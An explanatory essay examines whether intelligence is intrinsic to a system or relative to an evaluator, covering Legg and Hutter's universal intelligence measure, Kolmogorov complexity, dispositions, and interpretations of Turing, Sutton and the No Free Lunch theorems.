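# Is intelligence a property of a system or a relation between system and evaluator?

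## What the question asks, and the concepts it needs

The question is whether intelligence is a property of a system or a relation between the system and whoever evaluates it. This question, on the border between artificial intelligence and philosophy, comes up whenever someone uses a single score to rank two systems, such as two programs or a program and a person. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a score meant to belong to the system alone, roughly its average success across every environment that a computer could simulate. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills and rejected the idea of one absolute scale for all systems.

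Which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the evaluator, even when neither agent changes. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while agent B scores 0.5 in both. To get one number per agent, an evaluator has to decide how much each environment counts. If the first gets a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, A's overall score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, against 0.50 for B. If the evaluator swaps the weights, A's score drops to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and B ranks higher with the same 0.50.

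Someone who thinks intelligence is a property of the agent must hold either that one set of environment weights is correct or that the true score isn't a weighted sum of this kind. Someone who thinks it is a relation can accept both rankings, but will consider "A is more intelligent than B" incomplete unless the weights are specified.

Not every comparison is this delicate. An agent C that scored 0.95 and 0.3 would beat A under any weights, because it does better in both environments. The trouble starts when each of two agents has an environment where it wins, which is the normal case for systems as unlike as a chess program and a dog. (For A and B, the lead changes hands when the weight on the first environment passes 3/7, or about 0.43.)

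### Agents, environments and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An environment is anything an agent can act on that returns observations and rewards. A reward is a number, between 0 and 1 in Legg and Hutter's version, that measures how good the agent's current situation is. The agent and environment take turns, and the history is the record of their exchange so far. A policy is a rule that gives, for every possible history, the probability of each next action. In this framework an agent is nothing more than its policy, so its internal workings make no difference. A person pressing buttons on a keyboard counts as an agent.

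Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game using two 50-cent coins. Each round, the agent guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps the coins if it guesses right. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is 1 dollar or nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. So the policy "always guess 1" has an expected reward of 0.5 dollars per round, and no policy does better. Expected reward is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a lucky run doesn't raise it.

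If the coins are instead biased so that each lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%. "Always guess 1" now earns 0.32 per round. A policy that counts heads and adjusts its guess will do poorly at first and then earn close to 0.64. On fair coins the two policies earn nearly the same, so an evaluator who used only fair coins could hardly tell that one of them learns.

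Even within one environment, the evaluator has to choose how much early reward counts against late reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36. If both continue, the explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead afterwards. Which agent did better depends on the evaluator's choice, which is also a weighting, but over rounds instead of environments.

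### Kolmogorov complexity and the reference machine

An evaluator who wants the weights to reflect more than taste must base them on some feature of the environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity.

The definition needs a computer to refer to. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine once it has a description of it, much as one laptop can run any program. Pick one universal machine, call it the reference machine U, and the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

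K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

that is, the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. An irregular string such as 111010110000010…, continued at random to the same length, almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 512 can have such a program.

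Program lengths depend on the reference machine, but a standard argument bounds the difference. If U′ is another universal machine, some program q makes it imitate U. Given q followed by p, U′ prints whatever U would print from p. So moving from U to U′ increases the complexity of any string by at most the length of q, which is the same for all strings.

How reassuring this is depends on the length of the string. If q is a thousand bits long, it is negligible compared with a trillion irregular digits but much longer than a string of twenty. Some universal machine even has those twenty digits built in and prints them on a one-bit command. Legg and Hutter expect the added length to be small for "reasonable" machines, but concede that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine as the simplest.

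### Skill and ability

A test directly measures skill, which is how well a system performs a given task, however it came to do so. An ability is broader, and the tester infers it from performance on many tasks, ideally ones new to both the system and its builders. Chollet stresses that an ability is a theoretical construct, whereas a test score is a measurement. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had enough skill to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

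Psychologists make a similar distinction within people. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, a general capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has built up. A teenager can match an adult in fluid intelligence and still have much less crystallised intelligence.

### Properties, dispositions and relations

The title question contrasts a property with a relation. Philosophers draw more careful distinctions, and understanding the dispute about intelligence requires most of them.

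An intrinsic property is one that a thing has purely because of how the thing itself is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) opens with the example of mass, which it contrasts with weight. A dumbbell taken to the moon keeps the same mass, but its weight falls to about a sixth because weight depends on the gravity of whatever body is nearby. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a test based on perfect duplicates, which share all their intrinsic properties wherever they are but differ in their extrinsic ones when their surroundings differ.

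Weight is extrinsic but objective. The dumbbell weighs less on the moon, and anyone with a spring balance can check this. So proving that intelligence is extrinsic would not settle whether it is subjective.

A relation, such as "heavier than" or "a metre away from", holds between two or more things. A dumbbell's weight depends on a relation between the dumbbell and a planet, although we usually leave out the planet and speak of weight as a feature of the dumbbell alone. Many writers use "relational" and "extrinsic" interchangeably, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as a mistake. Having longer legs than arms is relational but not extrinsic, because the relation is between parts of the same body and any duplicate of that body would have the same property.

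Dispositions complicate the picture. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, uses the usual example of a fragile glass: fragility is the disposition, shattering is its manifestation, and striking is the circumstance that brings it out. A glass can be fragile for a century without anyone striking it. It can even be fragile, on a common view, when it sits in packing material and would survive a blow, because the packing only masks the fragility. (Some philosophers disagree. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing.)

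Many philosophers, including Lewis, have thought that dispositions are intrinsic, so that two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature would break, dissolve or conduct electricity in the same conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives a well-known counterexample from Sydney Shoemaker, in which a key that can open his front door loses that power when someone changes the lock, although the key itself stays the same. The standard reply is that the key only ever had the disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it still has. McKitrick later rejected this reply and added other cases of extrinsic dispositions, including visibility, vulnerability and weight. Seungbae Park disputes both her definition and her examples, so the matter is not settled.

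The key is a good model for an agent. A's score of 0.9 in one fully specified environment is like the power to open locks of a certain type. It describes what A would do under stated conditions, and it doesn't change when A's surroundings change. "Succeeds wherever it happens to be" is more like "opens Shoemaker's front door", because it can stop being true when the surroundings change. An overall score of 0.69 is not much like either, because it also depends on the weights.

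Comparing dispositions still requires weights. Suppose one glass breaks at a light tap in the cold and another at a light tap in the heat. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that the more fragile glass is the one that would break in a larger share of the cases in which something strikes it. But there are infinitely many possible cases, they do not all count equally, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tremendous task to find a non-arbitrary standard for comparing them. The same problem arose with A and B. Classifying intelligence as a disposition is therefore not enough to rank two agents.

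Ordinary speech leaves some of this unstated. "Arsenic is poisonous" normally means that it is poisonous to humans, but when we are talking about dogs or birds, the same word refers to a different disposition. "Intelligent" may or may not have a similar unstated qualification.

### Three ways in which a score can be relative

People who call an intelligence score relative can mean different things, and an argument that supports one of these claims may not support the others.

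They may mean that it is relative to environment weights, as in the opening example, where the agents' performance in each environment is fixed and only the total changes. Human testing has the same problem, because one test emphasises logical puzzles, another emphasises language, and different cultures value different abilities. Choosing the scope of a claim about intelligence, meaning the set of tasks it covers, is also a way of choosing weights, since leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero. Chollet holds that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity so that the weights don't depend on any culture or species, though they admit that changing the reference machine can still change which of two agents scores higher.

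A score can also be relative to priors and experience, meaning the knowledge built into a system and the information it received while learning the task. In the biased coin game, an agent programmed to always guess 2 earns 0.64 per round from the start, while the agent that counts heads reaches that rate after some losses. Over a long game their averages are almost equal, though only the agent that counts heads worked out what to guess. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with unlimited priors or unlimited training data. Similarly, a person who learns fast but had little education may do badly on a test of knowledge, and Legg and Hutter think it would be a mistake to call that person unintelligent. They see more promise in dynamic tests, where the tester sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each one, and looks at how well the person adapts.

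The last possibility is that the score depends on the evaluator's judgement or on the test conditions. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so the same rat may well score lower if the tester presents the same abstract problem with lights instead of odours. In the Turing test, where judges hold typed conversations and try to tell a machine from a human, the result varies with the judges. Legg and Hutter recall a human who failed it because a judge thought that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

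Bad test conditions can mask a rat's ability, just as packing can mask an object's fragility, and a better test would then reveal the ability. But when judges in a Turing test disagree, there is a better test to look for only if intelligence is more than the impression a system makes on them.

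## 1923–1999: Intelligence as a test score, an observer's judgement or success at goals

In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring published "Intelligence as the Tests Test It" in the *New Republic*. The US Army had tested more than a million recruits during the First World War, and psychologists and journalists were arguing in public about what the scores meant. Boring answered that intelligence is what the tests test. Nobody had an independent account of intelligence to check a test against, so psychologists had to begin by defining it as a capacity to do well in the tests, which they could measure, and broaden the definition later if further observation justified it.

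If Boring is right, no intelligence test can measure intelligence wrongly, and two tests can rank the same people differently without contradiction, because they measure different capacities. Whoever writes the test decides what "intelligence" means. But once the test is fixed, a score is a fact about the person who took it, regardless of who marks it.

The concession has limited effect when the test-takers are people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so swapping one reasonable test for another only partly changes the ranking. But that correlation was found in humans and need not hold for other systems. A tester could have learned nothing from Deep Blue's chess results about how it would do on arithmetic puzzles or vocabulary.

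### Turing's chess experiment

In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. In his view, we feel little temptation to credit something with intelligence if we can explain and predict its behaviour. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent, because one of them has worked out the rules it follows.

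Turing then described an experiment, which Proudfoot quotes in full in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. It needs three people and a "paper machine", a set of rules that a person carries out with pencil and paper, since programmable computers were hardly available in 1948. A and C are rather poor chess players. B operates the paper machine, and should be both a mathematician and a chess player to do so reasonably fast. C plays a game against either A or the machine, with moves sent between two rooms, and tries to tell which opponent it is. Turing thought C might find this quite difficult, and said he had done a rougher version of the experiment himself.

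In 1950 Turing extended the game from chess to conversation on almost any subject, creating what is now called the Turing test. In the first stage, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. In the second stage, a computer takes the man's part and the interrogator has to tell it from a human. The computer does well if it fools the interrogator at least as often as the man did.

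Most commentators have taken Turing's test to be behaviourist, so that a machine that behaves intelligently is intelligent. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, points out that the design makes little sense on that reading. A behaviourist could simply give the computer a series of tasks, without deception or a human contestant. It would also be odd to score the interrogator's mistakes, which might only show that the interrogator was gullible.

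### Intelligence as a response-dependent concept

Proudfoot argues instead that Turing treated intelligence as a response-dependent concept, one that applies to a thing partly because of how suitable observers react to it. Colour is the standard example. On a response-dependent theory, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. On Proudfoot's reading, Turing held that a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game in the actual world. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail the game.

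Such a theory depends on how it defines the normal observer and the normal conditions. Defining a normal judge as one who recognises intelligence correctly would make the formula true but useless. Proudfoot instead takes both definitions from Turing. The judge must be average, meaning not an expert about machines, and the conditions are those of the three-player game. The phrase "in the actual world" excludes an imaginary machine that passes by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation, because the table would be too big to exist. Turing's colleague Max Newman made a similar point about chess in a 1952 radio discussion. He said the Manchester computer could find the best move by analysing every possible variation, but this would take thousands of millions of years.

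Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, argues that the judge's reaction is more than an opinion, because the game filters out personal bias. The machine is out of sight, so its looks can't count against it. People also tend to see minds where there are none, and Turing reported that playing a paper machine felt like playing "something alive". The human contestant helps to control for this tendency, which should affect both contestants equally over enough trials. Judges are also suspicious, because they dread the embarrassment of taking a machine for a person. And Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll, so he can't have meant that intelligence is whatever society says it is.

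This gives a public standard that an individual judge can fail to meet. Intelligence still depends on judges in general, and Proudfoot accepts that the criterion is subjective in that sense.

Not everyone agrees that Turing held such a view. Peter Millican reads the passage as a warning against prejudice, and Turing did dismiss some objections to machine intelligence as "purely emotional" in the same report. Proudfoot replies that Turing used "emotional" in several senses, and that the judge can hardly be making a mistake by imagining intelligence in the machine when the test is meant to find out whether the judge does so. This is a good reply, but Turing's sentence is about what we *regard* as intelligent, and it gives a theory of what *is* intelligent only if we read "regard" as "rightly regard".

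### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, accepts that Turing's concept of intelligence was response-dependent but distinguishes two models of response-dependence. On the transparency model, having the property is just producing the right reaction in the right observers, as may be the case with red. On the reference-fixing model, the reactions only identify a property, whose underlying nature then determines what has it.

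Wheeler's example of the second model is water. People first identified water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but the word refers to whatever underlies those appearances, which turned out to be H₂O. Whether something is water therefore depends on whether it is H₂O, not on how it looks or tastes. For intelligence, Wheeler suggests that the underlying nature is a computational profile, a way of processing information that brains and machines made of different materials could share. A judge who finds a computer intelligent provisionally classifies it as intelligent, and engineers can reverse that classification if they later discover that it has the wrong kind of inner workings.

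The choice between these models decides which side of the title question Turing is on. Suppose a computer passes the test today, but the same program fails in twenty years because average interrogators have become better at spotting computers. The transparency model implies that the computer has stopped being intelligent without changing, like Shoemaker's key after the change of lock. Specifying today's judges for all time would avoid this, but the property would still be defined by its effect on them. On the reference-fixing model, the judges only pick out the property, which belongs to the computer itself, so an exact duplicate in a world without people would be just as intelligent. Wheeler's reading therefore puts Turing on the property side, while Proudfoot's puts him on the relation side if, as Wheeler argues, it commits him to the transparency model.

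Wheeler's best argument is that the transparency model gives a strange account of how experts go wrong. Turing evidently thought that a specialist who refuses to call a machine intelligent, merely because they fully understand its program, is making a mistake. On the transparency model, the specialist's verdict is wrong only in that it differs from the novice's, whereas on the reference-fixing model the specialist is wrong about the machine. Wheeler also thinks the transparency model may be circular, because it explains intelligence by judgements, and making a judgement already takes intelligence. Its explanation of redness avoids this problem because it relies on sensations, which aren't themselves red.

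The weak point in Wheeler's reading is the underlying property, since the passages in dispute never say what it is. In the 1952 discussion Turing even said that one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes "that we don't understand", which sits awkwardly with a hidden nature that research could uncover. Proudfoot draws the opposite conclusion from the 1948 report: if our state of mind counts for as much as the object's properties, then no computational structure is enough by itself to make a thing intelligent. (She promised a direct answer to Wheeler in a later paper.)

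The historical question is therefore still open. Wheeler's version handles error better as a theory of intelligence, but it has a risk that Proudfoot's doesn't, because the systems that impress judges may have no computational profile in common, just as "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals.

### Pask's conversations

In a text for Nicholas Negroponte's book *Soft Architecture Machines* (1975), the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask proposed that intelligence is a property an external observer ascribes to a conversation if and only if the dialogue shows understanding. In Pask's theory, a participant shows understanding of a topic by teaching it back, which includes both repeating it and explaining how to arrive at it.

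Turing's interrogator takes part in the conversation and judges one of the contestants, whereas Pask's observer judges the exchange from outside. If Pask is right, "How intelligent is this machine?" is an incomplete question until someone says whom the machine is talking to. One objection is that a person thinking alone is surely still intelligent. Pask could answer that the participants need not be separate people, because his theory allowed several points of view in one brain to converse. But that puts the conversation back inside a single system, which suits the view that intelligence is a property of the system. The external observer's role is less clear. If the understanding is already in the dialogue, the observer seems only to report it, but if it isn't there until someone ascribes it, Pask needs an account of who is competent to do so, which Turing's game supplied.

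### Success at goals

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, defined intelligence without mentioning a judge. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), an article for laymen first posted online in 1998, defines it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" presumably excludes whatever strength, speed or money contributes to success. McCarthy added that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees.

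This definition seems to support the view that intelligence is a property of a system, since whether a system achieves a goal doesn't depend on whether an observer is impressed. But McCarthy didn't think the definition was complete. In *What is artificial intelligence?*, he wrote that there was "not yet" a solid definition of intelligence that didn't relate it to human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

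A definition of intelligence in terms of goals also needs a way to tell whether a system has a goal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, addressed this in a short note, *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016). He argued that having a goal lies "in the relationship between the system and an observer" and is not really a property of the system. A system has a goal, for a given observer, if the observer can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A homeowner does best to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the room at a constant temperature. The engineer who repairs it does better to think about its mechanism, so for the engineer it has no goal. Similarly, a weak player does best to think of a chess computer as trying to win, but its programmer may find it easier to predict, and to beat, by thinking about how it works.

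The chess example closely resembles Turing's from 1948, in which the person who has found out the rules no longer sees intelligence. On Wheeler's reading, Turing would say that this person is mistaken, whereas Sutton holds that neither observer is mistaken.

Sutton credits the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described treating a system as having beliefs and goals as taking a "stance" towards it. But Dennett's version depends less on the observer than Sutton's. Wheeler quotes Dennett's view that a true believer is a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts, and Dennett insisted that whether the strategy succeeds is an objective matter. The homeowner and the engineer can agree that "it wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts the thermostat well, and differ only in whether they have a better way to predict it.

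That difference shrinks as systems become harder to follow. Sutton's programmer has the advantage only because, as he says in passing, the program "does not look very deep". If it searched far beyond what its author could work out, the author too would do best to assume that it will try to win. So the dependence on the observer is strongest for simple devices like thermostats, whose intelligence few people care about. (Later researchers have tried to make agency relative to an observer in formal terms.)

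An evaluator can also avoid having to guess an agent's goal by specifying it in advance, as reinforcement learning does with rewards. But the evaluator has then chosen what counts as success.

### What averages out when every task counts equally

Even with the goals settled, a single score requires weighting the tasks. In "No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization" (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods get the same score if every possible task counts equally, which seems the neutral choice.

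Their setting is a finite set of points, each of which has one of a finite number of values. A search method examines the points one at a time, never the same one twice, and can use the values it has found so far to choose where to look next. A function f assigns a value to every point, so each f is one possible task. Take any two methods a₁ and a₂, any number of steps m, and any sequence d of m values. Then

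Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over all possible functions and P is the probability that the method finds exactly the sequence d. Any score that depends only on the values found must therefore have the same average for both methods.

For example, suppose three boxes each hold one coin or nothing, which gives eight possible arrangements, and a searcher may open two boxes. A fixed method always opens boxes 1 and 2. An adaptive method opens box 1, then box 2 if it found a coin or box 3 if it didn't. Each method finds two coins in two of the arrangements, one coin in four and none in two, for an average of one coin.

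If we count only the four arrangements in which boxes 1 and 2 match, the fixed method still averages 1 coin, but the adaptive method averages 1.25, because an empty first box is now a good reason to avoid the second. In the other four arrangements, where boxes 1 and 2 differ, the adaptive method averages 0.75. Over all eight, it therefore averages 1 coin, the same as the fixed method.

The general proof relies on the same fact. Whatever values a method has found so far, the functions that agree with them are evenly divided among the possible values at any point it hasn't evaluated. Past values therefore don't help predict the next one, and a method that learns from them has no advantage over one that ignores them. The same reasoning applies to agents that act on their environment. If every possible observation and reward is equally common after every history and action, all policies have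 the same expected reward.

The theorem rules out a score that counts all possible tasks equally and still ranks one agent above another. It doesn't imply that all methods are equally good in practice. Nearly all the functions in such a large sum have no pattern, for the same reason that nearly all long strings have no short program, and nobody has shown that the tasks people care about also lack patterns.

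Unequal weights are necessary for such a ranking, but they aren't always enough. Suppose each box independently has a 90% chance of holding a coin. Arrangements with many coins then get far more weight than those with few, yet the fixed and adaptive methods both average 1.8 coins, because seeing inside one box doesn't help predict what is in the others. Learning improves the average only if the weights favour environments in which past observations help predict later ones. Legg and Hutter's weighting by simplicity does this, since an environment that a short program can generate must have some regularity for an agent to find.

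## 2000–2007: Legg and Hutter define intelligence as average success across all computable environments

Weighting environments by simplicity was first part of a design for an agent and only later a way to score agents. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, written by Marcus Hutter in 2000, described an idealised agent that he later named AIXI. Hutter argued that it was the most intelligent agent possible that makes no special assumptions about its environment. To define "most intelligent", he counted one agent as at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, is at least as high after every possible history. This rule doesn't rank two agents if each expects more reward than the other after some history.

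Shane Legg, then Hutter's doctoral student in Lugano, worked with him on a version that gives every agent a number. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) sketched it in two pages, and the full account followed in 2007.

Hutter built his ordering around AIXI, so AIXI's place at the top is no reason to call it intelligent. Legg (2008) acknowledged in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that anyone using such an ordering as a definition must still connect it to what people mean by "intelligence". So he and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions and tried to reach an equation.

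### Ten definitions reduced to one

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of intelligence. W. F. Dearborn had called it "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". W. V. Bingham had defined it as an organism's ability to solve new problems, and D. K. Simonton as a set of cognitive capacities that let people adapt and thrive wherever they find themselves.

Legg and Hutter saw the same features in all ten definitions. An individual interacts with something outside itself and can succeed or fail, which implies some goal. The individual also doesn't fully know what it is dealing with, or there would be little point in stressing learning and adaptation. They combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

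Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory, which their definition doesn't mention. A machine could therefore be intelligent by means that humans lack.

The sentence is a fair summary of the ten definitions, but Legg and Hutter chose those ten because they express a similar view. Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) contains more than seventy. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) used the list as the starting point for a survey of researchers. It describes the list as influential in AI but not representative of all research on intelligence, especially in philosophy and neuroscience.

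Anne Anastasi's definition, which is not among the ten, is awkward for anyone who thinks intelligence is a property. She defined intelligence as the combination of abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture". On that view a person could become less intelligent by emigrating, much as Shoemaker's key loses its power when someone changes the lock. Legg and Hutter reply that a culture is part of the agent's environment. Their measure covers success in every culture, so it stays the same when the person emigrates. Most of their case for an absolute measure depends on this reply, and the difficulty is how to combine success in different environments into a single score.

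They also rejected definitions that mention limited resources, such as Ray Kurzweil's, which includes the optimal use of time. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. But they did want a measure that rewards learning quickly from little data, because an agent that can do a task immediately may just have experience of it, and one that succeeds eventually may have tried everything.

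### Bounding the total reward

In the formal version, the agent is its policy, written π. The environment is a function μ, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history. For the game with two fair coins, μ assigns a probability of 1/4 to "two heads, reward 1" if the agent has just guessed 2. If the agent always guesses 1, π assigns probability 1 to that action after every history.

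Legg and Hutter use rewards to set the goal because an evaluator can't always explain a task in words, for example to a dog. As psychologists know from animal experiments, a poor score may then mean that the agent couldn't solve the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

To measure success in one environment, Legg and Hutter had to decide how to weigh early rewards against late ones. The usual method is to multiply each reward by a discount rate γ once for every round of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. An agent with this rate plans only about 1/(1 − γ) = 20 rounds ahead. But whatever γ the evaluator picks, some tasks require planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single definition, and leaving γ open would produce a different one for each value.

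Dropping the discount can leave an agent with no reward at all, as Hutter showed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). Suppose an agent earns l days of holiday by working for √l days in a row, and gets reward only on holiday. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and take the other 100 off. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only 72 days of holiday. An agent that lives for ever can always earn a longer holiday by working a bit longer first, so it never stops working and never gets any reward. Hutter called the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI.

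Legg and Hutter's solution was to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. The agent's success in an environment is then just its expected total:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1,

where rₖ is the reward in round k and E stands for the expected value. No discount rate appears. Legg's justification is that the set contains every environment of this kind, so every possible preference between early and late reward is in there somewhere.

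That is true, but the preferences still have to be weighted. One agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while the other explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 before earning 1.0. In an environment that multiplies the reward in round k by 2⁻ᵏ, the quick agent gets 0.9 in total and the explorer about 0.2. In one that multiplies the reward in each of 1,000 rounds by 1/1,000, the quick agent again gets 0.9 but the explorer gets 0.936. Both environments satisfy the bound, so which agent scores higher depends on how the environments are weighted, and choosing those weights now includes choosing between early and late reward.

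Some critics objected that rewards in the real world have no upper limit. Legg and Hutter answered that a reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the world, not something the universe provides. Pain from touching a hot stove is one such interpretation. They admitted that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between agent and environment, and said they put the goal system inside the environment for convenience. They couldn't put it inside the agent, because the agent could then give itself the maximum reward all the time.

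### Which environments count

A measure of success in "a wide range of environments" should include as many environments as possible, but Legg and Hutter include only computable ones. There are uncountably many probability functions of the right form. Most have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them by computer, and they would have little structure for an agent to learn.

They therefore restrict the set to computable environments, those whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can still involve chance, because a short program can state that a coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, even though no program can be relied on to reproduce an endless series of tosses. As far as anyone knew, the set also included the physical world, since no established law of physics is incomputable in this sense. If physicists found one, Legg and Hutter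 would expect a new theory of computation to follow, and they would rebuild the definition on that.

### Why simple environments count for more

An evaluator can't give every computable environment the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter decide which environments should count for more by considering the problem from the agent's perspective.

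An agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It has only its observations, and many hypotheses will fit them. An example from intelligence tests is the series 2, 4, 6, 8, where the expected next number is 10 because the kth number is 2k. But the formula

2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and then 58. (It is 2k plus 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), and the added part is zero for the first four numbers. Changing the 2 in front of the brackets can make the fifth number anything at all.) The data can't decide between these formulas. People answer 10 because they use Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable, and the test marks 10 as correct because its designers used the same principle.

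Using Occam's razor is sensible even though it sometimes fails. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". For twelve rounds, every "yes" wins the note, so any intelligent player will say yes in the thirteenth, and the questioner will then shoot them. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. The evaluator shouldn't reward that kind of luck on average, and Legg and Hutter conclude that simple environments should count for more, so that agents who use the razor score higher.

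Using Occam's razor to weight environments is the most disputable step in the derivation. Tests designed to reward using the razor can't also provide evidence that using it is intelligent, so anyone who uses the definition has to accept that beforehand. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the definition as a conscientious effort but rejects its appeal to the razor. However, weighting all environments equally isn't an alternative, as the No Free Lunch theorems showed for finite sets of tasks.

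### Complexity and difficulty

Many people think of intelligence as the ability to cope with hard problems, so it would be natural to weight environments by difficulty. Legg and Hutter use an extreme case to distinguish an environment's difficulty from its complexity. An environment could have such intricate connections between what the agent does and what it observes that describing it would take a very long program, yet pay the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even if it does nothing. That environment would be extremely complex but as easy as possible.

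They suggest that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. The razor isn't about solutions, though. It concerns which description of the world is likely to be right, and a description can be complicated in ways that have nothing to do with reward. So if the aim is to reward correct use of the razor, the weights have to follow the complexity of the environment. In his thesis Legg was less strict and wrote that weighting by the simplest good solution "may have some merit". (Environments that always pay don't affect the ranking in any case, because they add the same amount to every agent's score.)

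### The formula

Legg and Hutter measure an environment's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on the reference machine. The environment's weight in the average is 2 to the power −K(μ), so each extra bit halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. The weight halves because a bit has two possible values, so 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of producing a particular n-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Occam's razor alone wouldn't determine this rate, because it favors simpler hypotheses without specifying by how much.

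The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which represents the "wide range of environments" in the informal definition. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, its "ability to achieve goals" there. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and Σ means adding up weight times success over all the environments in E. Υ is the Greek letter upsilon.

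Legg and Hutter use a kind of reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights in the sum add up to at most 1. Every agent therefore has a score between 0 and 1. Legg's thesis describes this score as the reward the agent can expect if someone draws an environment at random, with simpler ones more likely, and doesn't tell the agent which one it is in.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. (Researchers tried to get round this with computable approximations from 2009 onwards.)

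### From random button-pressing to AIXI

To show that the formula matches intuition, Legg and Hutter compare a series of agents. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, leaving aside agents that try to do badly. It still earns some reward, because some environments give reward whatever it does, but it misses even the most obvious regularities.

Deep Blue also gets a very low score. Its success at chess is close to the maximum, but chess is only one environment and takes a fairly long program to describe. If the shortest such program has 1,000 bits, perfect chess adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to Deep Blue's score. If a trivial game that Deep Blue can't play has a 20-bit program, success in that game could add up to 2⁻²⁰, which is 2⁹⁸⁰ times as much.

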